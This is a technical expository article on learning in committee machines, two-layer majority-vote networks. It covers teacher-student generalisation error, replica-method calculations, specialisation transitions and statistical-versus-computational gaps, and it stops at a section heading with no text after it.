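# Learning committee machines: generalisation error and the gap between what the data allow and what efficient algorithms reach

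## The committee machine and the problem of learning it

A committee machine is a small two-layer neural network that sorts inputs into two classes by majority vote. Each unit in the first layer, the hidden layer, multiplies the inputs by its own adjustable weights, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The output unit takes the majority of these votes. Training changes only the hidden units' weights, and every vote always counts equally. Physicists, and later mathematicians, have used the committee machine as a model problem since the early 1990s. It is about the simplest network with a hidden layer, and one can calculate how well it will classify new inputs after training on a given number of examples.

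With N inputs collected in a vector x, and K hidden units with weight vectors w₁, …, w_K, the output is

σ(x) = sign( Σₖ sign(wₖ·x) ).

K is normally odd to avoid ties. When K = 2, sign(0) has to be set to 0, which adds a third label.

The committee machine dates from the 1960s. Duda and Nilsson (1965) listed it among several trainable pattern classifiers in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, a research proposal to a US Air Force laboratory. At least two pattern-recognition devices already used it, and training procedures existed, but Duda and Nilsson conceded that proofs about such procedures were usually hard to obtain. Later papers mostly cite Nilsson's book of the same year, *Learning Machines*.

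### What a vote can do that one unit cannot

A single threshold unit divides the input space with a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. A committee with as few as two inputs and three hidden units can produce a boundary that isn't flat. For example, we can take the weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (−1, −1) and work out the votes at six points, going anticlockwise around the origin.

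| Input (x₁, x₂) | Vote of unit 1 | Vote of unit 2 | Vote of unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| (1, −2) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| (2, −1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The three lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0 cut the plane into six wedges, and the output alternates from each wedge to the next. This happens because the three weight vectors add up to zero, so the vote is always two to one and crossing any of the lines reverses it. No single unit can reproduce these labels, even with an adjustable threshold b. Such a unit would need a·x + b > 0 at the three points labelled +1. Those points add up to (0, 0), so summing the three inequalities gives b > 0. The three points labelled −1 also add up to (0, 0), so they require b < 0, which is a contradiction.

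The extra power depends on the hidden units differing from one another. Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, considers hidden units whose weight vectors all contain a fixed share of a common vector w₀. As K grows, the output of such a committee agrees with sign(w₀·x) on almost every input, so the network behaves like a single unit.

### Varieties of committee machine

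In a fully connected committee, every hidden unit receives all N inputs, so there are KN weights to learn. In a tree committee, each hidden unit receives a separate block of N/K inputs, so there are N weights and only one path from any input to the output. Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky analysed both in *Broken symmetries in multilayered perceptrons* (1992). Calculations are easier for the tree because, if the inputs are independent, the sums inside different hidden units are too.

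A soft committee machine replaces the inner sign function with a smooth function g, such as tanh or the error function erf. Its output is usually the real number (1/√K) Σₖ g(wₖ·x/√N), though one can still take the sign of it. The smoothness allows training by gradient descent, which doesn't work with the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta, 2026) combines the tree and soft variants, using erf units. The second-layer weights in that model are not all equal, but they are still fixed and known in advance.

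Urbanczik's reason for leaving the second layer out of the learning is that the theory applies when N is much larger than K, so K extra parameters should not matter much beside the KN others. Fixing every vote at +1, rather than using a mixture of +1 and −1, also loses nothing in the sign committee, because reversing a vote has the same effect as reversing the signs of that unit's weights.

The weights may be real numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or binary, either +1 or −1. With binary weights there are finitely many possible networks, and a finite number of examples per weight can be enough to identify the right one exactly. Real weights can only be approximated more closely as the number of examples per weight grows.

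### Teacher and student

To speak of learning one needs a rule to learn. In the standard setting the rule is another committee machine, the teacher. The version of Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, runs as follows:

1. Draw the teacher's weights at random from a known distribution, for example a standard Gaussian.
2. Draw P input vectors whose N components are independent standard Gaussian numbers.
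3. Label each input with the teacher's output.
4. Give the P labelled examples to a student with the same architecture. The student's designer knows the distribution of the teacher's weights, but not the weights.

Success is measured by the generalisation error, which for ±1 labels is the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new input. A perfect student always exists, because the student could be a copy of the teacher. This setting is more favourable than practice, where nobody knows the architecture behind the data, but it ensures that any remaining error comes from too few examples or a failure of the training method, rather than from a network too weak for the task. A committee teacher is also a harder test than the single-unit teachers of some earlier studies, whose rules one flat boundary could represent.

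The two networks can be compared using far fewer numbers than the KN needed to compare them weight by weight. For Gaussian inputs, the sums inside the hidden units are jointly Gaussian, and their correlations depend only on the inner products between weight vectors. These inner products, suitably normalised, are called overlaps. The main ones form a K × K table, Rₖₗ = wₖ·w*ₗ/N, where w*ₗ is the weight vector of the teacher's l-th hidden unit. An entry near 1 means that student unit k closely matches teacher unit l, and an entry near 0 means that the two are unrelated. All the overlaps together, including those among the student's own units, determine the generalisation error.

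In a fully connected committee, the table is ambiguous because swapping the weight vectors of two hidden units only reorders the terms in the sum of votes, which leaves the output unchanged for every input. A student with K = 3 therefore has 3! = 6 versions that fit the data equally well, and one with K = 10 has 3,628,800. The tree committee lacks this symmetry because swapping two weight vectors would apply each to the other's block of inputs.

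Schwarze and Hertz, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, therefore number the student's units in the most favourable order and look for overlaps equal to R + Δ on the diagonal of the table and R everywhere else. If Δ = 0, every student unit resembles every teacher unit equally, and the student is unspecialised. If Δ > 0, the student has begun to specialise, with each of its units starting to align with its own teacher unit.

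### How to count examples

The calculations let N and P go to infinity at a fixed ratio, so results are stated as ratios rather than numbers of examples. One ratio is samples per input, α = P/N. The other is samples per weight, the number of examples divided by the number of learned weights, which in a fully connected committee is α̃ = P/(KN) = α/K. Samples per weight is the natural measure when K is large, since a network with ten times as many learned weights can be expected to need roughly ten times as many examples.

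The literature uses α for both. Schwarze and Hertz define α as P/N in their section on trees and as P/(KN) in their section on fully connected committees. Aubin and colleagues keep α for P/N and write α̃ for α/K. Urbanczik gives the tree N inputs per hidden unit, hence KN in total, and sets α = P/(KN). The choice makes no difference for a tree once everything is in samples per weight, but misreading α for a fully connected committee introduces an error of a factor of K.

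One figure shows what is at stake. For fully connected committees with many hidden units and Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues place the transition to specialisation at α̃ ≈ 7.65. With K = 10 and N = 1,000 there are 10,000 weights, and 7.65 samples for each makes 76,500 examples, or α = 76.5. A reader who took 7.65 for samples per input would arrive at 7,650. (The threshold strictly belongs to the limit of large K, so for ten hidden units the conversion is exact but the threshold only indicative.)

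### Temperature, typical states and transitions

The method behind most of these results goes back to Elizabeth Gardner, who in the late 1980s studied networks through volumes in the space of weights. Each labelled example rules out the weight vectors that misclassify it, and the method calculates how much volume remains. For a single unit and random labels, Gardner found that the volume vanishes at P = 2N, which agrees with the capacity of two patterns per weight that Duda and Nilsson had quoted in 1965. When a teacher supplies the labels, the volume shrinks but never vanishes, because it contains the teacher's own weights. In 1992, Barkai and colleagues extended the random-label problem to committees, and Schwarze and Hertz studied a committee learning from another committee.

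Temperature extends the idea to students that make mistakes. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, model training as a noisy process that ends in a Gibbs distribution, in which a student with E training errors has probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The temperature T is the level of noise. At T = 1 each additional error multiplies a student's probability by 0.37. At T = 5 the factor is 0.82, so the training set has much less influence. As T approaches 0, only the students with the fewest errors remain.

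In a large network, a student drawn from this distribution almost always has the same overlap with the teacher, although any overlap is possible in principle. The total probability of all students with overlap R behaves like e^(N f(R)), where f(R) is, up to a constant, the free entropy at that overlap. If f is higher by 0.01 at one overlap than at another, the first is about 22,000 times as probable for N = 1,000, and about 10⁴³ times for N = 10,000. The overlap at which f is highest therefore describes practically every student, and physicists call it the typical state. The worst student that fits all the examples may generalise much worse than the typical one, and Urbanczik notes that the difference is large for certain multilayer networks.

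Trouble starts when f has two maxima. Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, illustrates this with a polynomial of the fourth degree. Turned upside down, so that maxima mark the stable states, and rescaled to overlaps between 0 and 1, it becomes f(R) = −bR² + 4R³ − 3R⁴. This is a toy and not the free entropy of any committee. The number b stands for the scarcity of data and falls as examples accumulate. At b = 1.25 the curve looks like this:

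```
f(R)
 |                                 *****
 |                              ***     **
 |                            **          *
 |                          **             *
 |****                    **                *
 |    ****              **                   *
 |        ****       ***                     *
 |            *******                         *
 +--------------------------------------------------
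  R = 0          R = 0.30            R = 0.70      R = 1
```

When b is above 1.5, the only maximum is at R = 0, where the student has learned nothing. At b = 1.5 a second maximum appears at R = 0.5. The sample size at which a locally stable state appears or disappears is called a spinodal. At first the new maximum is lower than the old one, so the typical student still has R = 0. At b = 4/3 the two maxima are equally high, and just below that value the typical overlap jumps from 0 to 2/3. This is a first-order transition, like the freezing of water.

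The maximum at R = 0 remains after the transition but is now metastable. Hardly any student drawn from the distribution would be there, but for an algorithm that starts there and changes the weights in small steps, every direction leads downhill. The dip in the sketch is only 0.029 deep, but for N = 1,000 that makes students at the bottom of the dip about three trillion times less probable than those at R = 0, and the time needed to cross by chance grows exponentially with N. In the toy model the metastable state lasts until a second spinodal at b = 0. Real committees vary. Schwarze and Hertz found that the poor state eventually disappears in a tree with binary weights but stays metastable in the fully connected committee however many examples one adds. In the large fully connected committee with Gaussian weights, the good state first appears at a spinodal at α̃ ≈ 7.17, a little before the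 transition at 7.65.

### What the data allow and what can be computed

Learning a committee machine thus raises two questions, which can have different answers. The first is what the data allow with unlimited computing time. For binary weights and ±1 labels, counting bits gives a rough lower limit on the number of examples needed. The teacher's weights contain KN bits, apart from a negligible saving because the units are interchangeable, and each label conveys at most one bit, so fewer than one example per weight cannot determine the teacher. The full calculation is needed to find the actual number and how the error falls as the number of examples approaches it.

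When the examples determine a binary teacher, trying every student would find it, but with K = 3 and N = 100 there are 2³⁰⁰ students, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try in a reasonable time. A usable algorithm has to avoid this exhaustive search, and the metastable state may then prevent it from reaching the teacher. For committees with many hidden units, Aubin and colleagues found a wide range of sample sizes in which a low error is attainable in principle but approximate message passing, the best efficient algorithm known for this setting, remains at a high error.

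## Calculating the generalisation error

Physicists calculate how low an error the data allow in four steps. They first write the generalisation error as a function of the overlaps. They then define a partition function and average its logarithm over training sets, which shows which overlaps are typical. Next they assume symmetries that reduce the overlaps to a few numbers, and finally they look for the maximum of the resulting formula over those numbers. The averaging and the symmetry assumptions are not fully rigorous, although Aubin and colleagues have since proved the formula for committees up to one inequality.

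### From overlaps to an error

For a single unit the error is an angle. The weight vectors of student and teacher span a plane, and only the part of an input that lies in this plane affects either output. For Gaussian inputs, that part points in every direction with equal probability. The two decision boundaries cut the plane along two lines, which meet at the angle arccos R, where R is the overlap of the weight vectors. Student and teacher disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines, so the probability of disagreement is

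ε = arccos(R)/π.

An overlap of R = 0 gives an error of 1/2, and R = 1/2 gives 1/3. A small error requires an overlap very close to 1, since the error is still 0.144 at R = 0.9 and 0.045 at R = 0.99.

The student and the teacher each output the sign of a sum of K votes. As K grows, the two sums become jointly Gaussian. The one-unit argument then applies with these sums in place of the weighted sums, and the error is arccos(γ)/π, where γ is the correlation between the two sums of votes. A student unit and a teacher unit whose weight vectors have overlap ρ disagree with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the average product of their votes is (2/π) arcsin ρ. Summing these averages over all K² student-teacher pairs and dividing by K gives γ.

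Aubin and colleagues write the table of overlaps with q_d + q_a/K on the diagonal and q_a/K everywhere else. In the notation of Schwarze and Hertz, q_d is Δ and q_a/K is R. The K diagonal pairs contribute (2/π) arcsin q_d. Each of the K(K − 1) other pairs has a tiny overlap, for which the arcsine is practically the overlap itself, and together they contribute (2/π) q_a. Hence

γ = (2/π)(q_a + arcsin q_d),  ε = arccos(γ)/π.

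So q_d is the specialised part of the overlap and q_a is the shared part. The quantity q_a + q_d is the overlap between the sum of the student's weight vectors and the sum of the teacher's, and it cannot exceed 1.

Suppose that the student has found the teacher's total vector exactly but has not specialised at all, so that q_a = 1 and q_d = 0. Then γ = 2/π ≈ 0.637, and the error is arccos(2/π)/π ≈ 0.280. Replacing the student's hidden units with a single unit whose weight vector is the total vector gives a lower error from the same knowledge. This unit's weighted sum is Gaussian, and its correlation with the teacher's sum of votes equals the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian number, √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The error is then arccos(√(2/π))/π ≈ 0.206. The committee does worse because its individual votes depend on features of its weight vectors that are unrelated to the teacher.

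### Gibbs error and Bayes-optimal error

These two numbers correspond to different ways of predicting. A Gibbs student is one network drawn at random from the distribution over weights given the data. Bayes-optimal prediction outputs the majority label among all such networks, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that networks with 80% of the probability label some input +1. If the student's designer knows the distribution of the teacher's weights, the teacher is a typical draw from the same distribution as these networks, so its label is +1 with probability 0.8. The Bayes-optimal prediction is +1, which is wrong with probability 0.2. A Gibbs student is wrong when it and the teacher give different labels, which happens with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In general, if the less likely label has probability p, the two error probabilities are p and 2p(1 − p), so a Gibbs student errs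 at most twice as often as the optimal prediction.

For large committees the Gibbs error is arccos(γ)/π, and the formulas of Aubin and colleagues imply that the Bayes-optimal error is arccos(√γ)/π. Averaging over networks removes the random part of each student's sum of votes, and the remainder has correlation √γ with the teacher's sum. At q_a = 1 and q_d = 0 the Bayes-optimal error is again 0.206, so in the unspecialised limit no prediction from the available knowledge has a lower error than the single unit with the total vector.

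Papers report different measures of error. Schwarze and Hertz, in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, give the probability that a student drawn from the Gibbs distribution misclassifies a random input. Urbanczik gives this probability for students that make no training errors. Aubin and colleagues define the Bayes-optimal error as half the mean-square difference between the teacher's label and the posterior mean, which is the average of all the networks' outputs and usually lies somewhere between −1 and 1. In the example the posterior mean is 0.6, so this error is ½(0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6²) = 0.32. In general, this error equals the Gibbs student's probability of error. Their Gibbs error is half the mean-square difference between two labels. Since a wrong label is off by 2, this is twice the probability of error.

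| Quantity | 80/20 example | Large K, q_a = 1, q_d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the Bayes-optimal label is wrong | 0.20 | 0.206 |
| Probability that a Gibbs student's label is wrong | 0.32 | 0.280 |
| "Bayes-optimal error" of Aubin and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.280 |
| "Gibbs error" of Aubin and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.561 |

The plateau near 0.28 in their learning curve for large committees is therefore the error rate of a Gibbs student. A predictor chosen to minimise labelling errors could reach 0.206 from the same data, without any specialisation.

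With two hidden units the conversion needs more care, because the label can be 0. Aubin writes the error for K = 2 as a four-dimensional integral and evaluates it by random sampling. There is a shortcut. With sign(0) = 0, the output of a two-unit committee is exactly half the sum of its votes, so the arcsine rule applies directly and half the mean-square error is

¼ − (arcsin q₀₀ + arcsin q₀₁)/(2π),

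where q₀₀ is the diagonal overlap and q₀₁ the off-diagonal one. An ignorant student starts at 1/4 and not at 1/2, since the teacher's two votes cancel on half of all inputs. A student that knows the total vector and nothing else has q₀₀ = q₀₁ = 1/2, for which the formula gives 1/12.

### Averaging the logarithm

The remaining task is to find the overlaps that a given number of examples produces. If E(w) is the number of training errors made by a network with weights w, the partition function is

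Z = ∫ dP₀(w) e^(−E(w)/T),

where P₀ is the distribution of the weights before any data. As T approaches 0, Z becomes the share of all networks that fit every example. If one restricts the integral to networks with a chosen overlap, ln Z/N becomes the function f(R) of the previous section.

Z depends on the training set, which is random. Urbanczik gives a scaling argument that ln Z/N varies between training sets with a variance of order 1/N, so the average of ln Z/N describes practically every large training set. The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate, but the average of Z is easy because the examples are independent and contribute P identical factors. The annealed approximation therefore uses ln⟨Z⟩ in place of ⟨ln Z⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the average over training sets.

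The annealed average can mislead because a few rare training sets can dominate ⟨Z⟩. Suppose Z equals e^(−N) for almost every training set but equals 1 with probability e^(−N/2). The average of Z is then about e^(−N/2), so the annealed value of (ln Z)/N is −1/2, while the typical value is −1. For N = 100, the training sets that cause this difference have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². Urbanczik points to the same effect in Gardner's problem of one unit and random labels. The average volume of weights that fit P examples there is 2^(−P) for every P, and this formula doesn't show the limit at P = 2N.

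A single unit with N binary weights has 2^N possible weight vectors, and each random label rules out half of them on average. This suggests that the unit can fit up to one random example per weight, but this estimate is too high. The replica calculation, which averages the logarithm of the number of remaining vectors, gives 0.83 examples per weight, and computer simulations agree with it. Urbanczik also derives an upper bound of 0.85 from the results for real weights.

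At high temperature, one example hardly changes a student's probability, so Z varies little from one training set to the next and the annealed approximation becomes accurate. For the fully connected committee, Schwarze and Hertz found that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the learning curve, including the sudden drop, but puts the transitions at considerably different sample sizes from the replica calculation. The replica calculation also predicts that the error of the unspecialised state falls as the temperature rises, while the annealed approximation gives an error that does not depend on temperature.

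### The replica calculation

The replica method gets at the average logarithm through the powers of Z. When n is close to 0, Zⁿ is approximately 1 + n ln Z, so that

⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (1/n) ln⟨Zⁿ⟩ as n → 0.

Nobody can average Zⁿ directly for fractional n, but for whole numbers it is feasible:

1. Take n students, called replicas, that learn from the same training set. Their joint partition function is Zⁿ.
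2. Average over the inputs. The sums inside the hidden units of all the replicas and the teacher are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps, so the inputs drop out of the calculation.
3. Replace the integral over weights by an integral over overlaps. Every choice of overlaps contributes a term that is exponential in N, so for large N only the largest term matters.
4. Find an expression for this term that also makes sense when n is not a whole number, and let n shrink to 0.

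The last step is doubtful because values at whole numbers do not fix a function between them, and because the calculation takes N to infinity before n goes to 0, although the identity requires the opposite order. Oddly, the maximum over the overlap q between replicas also becomes a minimum once n drops below 1. Urbanczik explains that at n = 1 there is only one replica, so nothing can depend on q. Close to n = 1, the dependence on q is proportional to n − 1, which changes sign there. A value of q that varies continuously with n and gives the maximum just above 1 must therefore give the minimum just below.

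In Gardner's problem one can check the outcome against an exact result. The method gives the typical value of ln Z/N as the minimum over q of

½[q/(1 − q) + ln(1 − q)] + α⟨ln H(−z√(q/(1 − q)))⟩,

where H(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds x, and the average is over a Gaussian z. As q approaches 1, the whole expression behaves like (2 − α)/4 times q/(1 − q). For α below 2 it has a finite minimum. For α above 2 it falls to minus infinity, which means that no solutions are left. The mathematician Ludwig Schläfli's exact count of the ways in which a hyperplane can divide P points has the same threshold. Successes of this sort are why *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024), a study of much wider networks, describes the method as non-rigorous but widely conjectured to give exact predictions.

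### Two symmetry assumptions

Even when n is a whole number, the largest term in step 3 depends on a K × K table of overlaps for every pair of replicas. Replica symmetry is the assumption that all these pairs have the same table, q. This means that almost all pairs of students drawn at random from the distribution have the same table of overlaps.

This assumption is safest when the student's designer knows how the teacher was drawn. The teacher then behaves like one more replica, a property physicists call the Nishimori identity. The overlap between a student and the teacher therefore equals the overlap between two students, and a single table describes both. *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (Barbier, 2019) proved that in this setting the table settles on one value as N grows, provided that one adds a suitable small perturbation to the problem. The paper's examples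 include the committee machine with a fixed number of hidden units.

Replica symmetry can fail in other settings. Urbanczik notes that the assumption is wrong for a single unit given more random labels than it can fit, and for noisy teachers when training pushes the number of errors too close to its minimum. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies minimising a training loss in multi-index models, which depend on the input only through a few weighted sums and include committees. Its calculation does not assume replica symmetry, and replaces a few overlap parameters with a non-decreasing function.

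Under committee symmetry, which the large-K formulas above already use, all diagonal entries of q are equal, and so are all off-diagonal entries. For K = 10, this reduces the number of independent entries from 55 to two. Urbanczik wrote in 2002 that he knew of nobody who had solved the random-label problem for K = 3 without a simplification of this kind. The evidence that the assumption is harmless is mostly indirect. For K = 2, Aubin and colleagues looked for solutions in which the two diagonal entries differ and found none.

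### The replica-symmetric potential

With n gone, the calculation for known teacher distributions ends in a function of two K × K tables, the replica-symmetric potential

f(q, r) = ψ(r) + αΨ(q) − ½ Tr(rq),

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The free entropy per input, ln Z/N, is the value obtained by minimising f over q and then maximising over r. Both functions in the formula are free entropies of estimation problems with only K unknowns.

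ψ(r) belongs to the problem of estimating the K teacher weights attached to one input. The observer receives these weights multiplied by the square root of r, plus Gaussian noise of unit variance. The table r thus measures how much all the examples together reveal about a single input's weights.

Ψ(q) comes from the problem of predicting one label. Each hidden unit's sum is a part known to the student, whose size depends on q, plus an unknown Gaussian remainder. For noiseless ±1 labels, Ψ(q) is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the correct label. The formula multiplies Ψ(q) by α because there are α examples per input dimension.

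The trace couples the two problems. Setting the derivatives of f to zero gives q = 2∇ψ(r) and r = 2α∇Ψ(q). Better knowledge of the weights makes each label more informative, which in turn improves knowledge of the weights. A solution is a pair of tables, q and r, that satisfies both equations. Applied repeatedly, the same equations describe the progress of approximate message passing.

For one unit with Gaussian weights one can eliminate r, which leaves

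f(q) = ½[q + ln(1 − q)] + αΨ(q).

*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) gives this formula, multiplied by two, and credits its proof to Barbier and colleagues in 2019. The bracket is a penalty that grows with q, because few weight vectors lie close to the teacher. The term with Ψ is the reward for fitting the labels. At q = 0 each label has probability 1/2, so Ψ = −ln 2 ≈ −0.693. At q = 1/2 the integral can be evaluated exactly, giving Ψ = −1/2, and the penalty is −0.097. With one example per weight, f is therefore −0.597 at q = 1/2, against −0.693 at q = 0. The maximum of f reaches q = 1/2 at about 1.04 examples per weight. A Gibbs student is then wrong on a third of new inputs and the Bayes-optimal prediction on a quarter.

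For a large committee with Gaussian weights, the potential of Aubin and colleagues becomes

½[q_a + ln(1 − q_a − q_d)] + ½[K q_d + (K − 1) ln(1 − q_d)] + αΨ(γ).

Here Ψ is the same function as for one unit, with γ in place of q. Learning the total vector requires no more information than learning a single weight vector, but the information required for specialisation is proportional to K. When the number of examples is comparable to the number of inputs, the committee can therefore learn only the total vector, described by q_a. Specialisation requires a number of examples comparable to the number of weights.

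### How a wrong assumption shows

A wrong symmetry assumption often leads to an impossible result, such as a negative entropy when the weights are binary. With binary weights, the entropy of a state is the logarithm of the number of networks in it, and that number is at least one if the state exists, so the entropy cannot be negative. Schwarze and Hertz obtained a negative entropy for the unspecialised state of the binary committee at low temperature and large sample sizes, and concluded that the correct description of this state must break replica symmetry. A negative entropy is not evidence of a wrong assumption when the weights are real, because the entropy is then the logarithm of a volume, which is negative for any volume below one.

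In their simulations with 99 inputs, 5 or 15 hidden units and a temperature of 0.5, the training error departed from the replica-symmetric predictions, but the generalisation error of the unspecialised state agreed well with them. The negative entropy is therefore a reason to distrust some predictions for that state, but not necessarily the predicted generalisation error.

Another test, due to the physicists de Almeida and Thouless, also works for real weights. It checks whether the symmetric solution is stable against small fluctuations that make the overlaps between different pairs of replicas unequal. The solution is unstable if the second derivative of the replica free entropy has the wrong sign in the direction of any such fluctuation. A solution that passes can still be wrong, because the test only detects alternatives close to it. For a single binary unit with random labels, for instance,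 the entropy turns negative while the symmetric solution still passes this test.

### What has a proof

Aubin and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, the replica-symmetric potential gives the correct free entropy as N goes to infinity with the number of hidden units fixed. They first proved this for bounded weights, smooth output functions and labels with a little added noise, then used approximation arguments to extend it to Gaussian weights, sign units and noiseless labels.

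Their method, adaptive interpolation, gradually deforms the committee problem into the two small estimation problems as a parameter t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the labels come from the real committee. As t increases, artificial Gaussian sums, each with a known and an unknown part, replace the sums inside the hidden units, and the student receives increasingly precise noisy measurements of the teacher's weights. At t = 1 no connection remains between different inputs or different examples, and the free entropy reduces to ψ, Ψ and a simple correction.

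The proof follows the change in free entropy along this path. The change contains an unwanted term that depends on the difference between the actual overlap and a table q(t), which sets how fast the known part grows. We can choose q(t) freely, and the adaptive choice sets it equal to the average overlap at each t, which makes the unwanted term vanish if the overlap stays close to its average. Keeping r constant along the path gives a lower bound on the free entropy, and letting r follow the overlap gives an upper bound with the same value.

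The proviso depends on an unproven claim, which the paper labels Assumption 1. By the available theorem, the overlap stays close to its average for most small perturbations of the path's starting point. Using the theorem all along the path requires that nearby paths do not bunch together, which follows if two sums of derivatives are non-negative. Aubin and colleagues proved this for one sum and assumed it for the other. When slightly more is revealed about the sums inside the hidden units, each entry of the overlap table responds to the change in the corresponding entry of the known part. The assumption is that these responses do not add up to a negative number.

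With one hidden unit there is only one response, and it cannot be negative because additional information never lowers the average overlap. With several units, additional information still cannot make the table worse as a whole, but this does not determine the sign of the sum of the individual responses. The inequality looks plausible, and the paper's results show no sign of a violation, but it needs a separate argument.

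Nobody appears to have supplied one for the committee machine yet. Aubin still stated the theorem with the assumption in December 2020. Other researchers have studied related models by showing that the free entropy approximately satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a differential equation from classical mechanics. *Hamilton-Jacobi equations for inference of matrix tensor products* (2020) handles K × K tables and establishes the limit for tensor models of even order, but it gives only an upper bound for most odd orders. *Free energy of multi-layer generalized linear models* (2021) applies the approach to layered models in which single numbers replace the tables, and neither result covers the committee machine.

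The learning curves require two steps beyond the theorem, which is about the free entropy. First, the overlap must converge to the maximising q. This convergence is proved only if the student receives some additional information about the teacher, though a vanishingly small amount is enough. Second, the formulas for large K, including the potential with q_a and q_d, come from a heuristic expansion made after taking N to infinity. The transition at 7.65 examples per weight therefore depends on this expansion and on committee symmetry as well as on Assumption 1.

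## Learning curves when each hidden unit has its own inputs

In a tree committee, each K × K table of overlaps reduces to one number. When k ≠ l, student unit k and teacher unit l receive different blocks of inputs, so their weighted sums are independent whatever the weights are. Only the overlaps between units in the same position matter, and since all positions are equivalent, Schwarze and Hertz assume that these overlaps are equal. Two numbers remain: R, the overlap between a student unit and its teacher unit, and q, the overlap between the corresponding units of two students. At T = 0, R and q are equal if the student's designer knows the distribution of the teacher's weights.

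### The single-unit equations with a different overlap

The K votes in a tree are independent of one another, so by the central limit theorem their sum is nearly Gaussian when K is large, and the sums of two students have correlation γ = (2/π) arcsin q. A single unit also outputs the sign of a Gaussian number. As Urbanczik shows, the part of the calculation that involves the labels is therefore the same as for a single unit, with γ in place of q. The other part, the penalty for lying close to the teacher, doesn't change at all, because it depends on the N weights and not on their division into blocks. For Gaussian weights at T = 0 the free entropy becomes

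½[q + ln(1 − q)] + αΨ(γ), with γ = (2/π) arcsin q,

and a Gibbs student's error is arccos(γ)/π.

The replacement raises the error at a given overlap. At q = 0.9, the tree misclassifies 24.7% of new inputs, compared with 14.4% for a single unit. At q = 0.99, the figures are 13.6% and 4.5%. Even when each unit votes correctly on 95.5% of inputs, a large committee nearly always contains some wrong votes, and these can change the outcome when the vote is close.

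### Real-valued weights

With real-valued weights, Schwarze and Hertz found no phase transition at any sample size or temperature. The error falls smoothly, and at T = 0 it approaches 1.25/α, which is twice the value for a single unit.

The factor of two comes from the arcsine. Close to the teacher, the error ε is proportional to (1 − q)^(1/2) for a single unit and to (1 − q)^(1/4) for the tree. Up to constants, the penalty ½ ln(1 − q) is therefore m ln ε, with m = 1 for the single unit and m = 2 for the tree. The term for fitting the labels is −αCε in both cases, with the same constant C ≈ 1.6, because Ψ and the error both depend only on γ. The sum m ln ε − αCε is largest at ε = m/(αC), which is 0.62/α for the single unit and 1.25/α for the tree. Bayes-optimal prediction reduces the tree's error by a factor of √2, to about 0.88/α.

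The result relies on the Gaussian approximation, which fails when student and teacher are so similar that hardly any votes differ. Urbanczik therefore requires K(1 − γ) to be large. On the 1.25/α curve, 1 − γ is about 7.7/α², so α must be well below 2.8√K, which is 28 for a committee of 100 units. Monasson and Zecchina, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, derived the same decay and conjectured that the error drops to half this value once α is of order K.

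The smooth curve also depends on what the student minimises. In Schwarze and Hertz's work, it minimises the number of wrong labels. Annesi and colleagues use smooth erf units, and their student minimises the squared difference between its real-valued output and the label, plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. If the labels are also real numbers and λ is small, the error falls almost to zero once there are more labels than weights (α > 1).

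Labels of ±1 are harder for this student, whose output generally can't equal them exactly. With these labels and small λ, replica symmetry fails over an intermediate range of α, in which the students with the lowest loss form clusters within clusters. Beyond this range the error drops sharply as the student recovers the teacher. The drop is discontinuous at λ = 0.001 and continuous at larger λ. The errors from gradient descent with N = 2,000 and K = 20, averaged over 20 runs, agreed well with the predictions, including in the intermediate range. So a tree with real-valued weights can have a first-order transition if its training loss doesn't match the way the teacher produces labels.

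### Binary weights and the jump to perfect generalisation

With binary weights, Schwarze and Hertz found a jump from poor to perfect generalisation at every temperature. At T = 1 the jump occurs at α = 1.98. Above that value the typical student is an exact copy of the teacher, but the poor state remains metastable up to a spinodal at α = 3.56.

The reason is easiest to see at high temperature. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives a formula for the limit in which α and T both grow while α/T stays fixed. Written as a free entropy, it is

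f(R) = s(R) − (α/T) ε(R),

where e^(N s(R)) is the number of binary students with overlap R, and ε(R) is their error. At R = 1 there is one student, the teacher's copy, and it makes no errors, so f = 0.

Flipping a small share x = 0.001 of this student's weights gives a large tree an error of 9%, against 2% for a single unit. As x shrinks, the tree's error falls only as x^(1/4), whereas s(R) is about x ln(1/x), which is far smaller. There are therefore too few students close to the teacher to offset their errors, so R = 1 is a local maximum of f for any positive α/T.

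At small α the other maximum, at R < 1, is higher. Evaluating the formula shows that this maximum drops below zero at α = 1.48T, where the typical student still errs on about 44% of new inputs, and vanishes at α = 2.67T. For a single unit the corresponding values are 1.70T and 2.08T. The tree therefore jumps earlier, but its poor state lasts longer. It jumps earlier because a student with a given overlap makes more errors, so the examples count more heavily against it. The poor state lasts longer because the tree's error is fairly flat at intermediate overlaps and steep only near the teacher, so a small improvement in the weights removes few errors.

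### The hysteresis experiment

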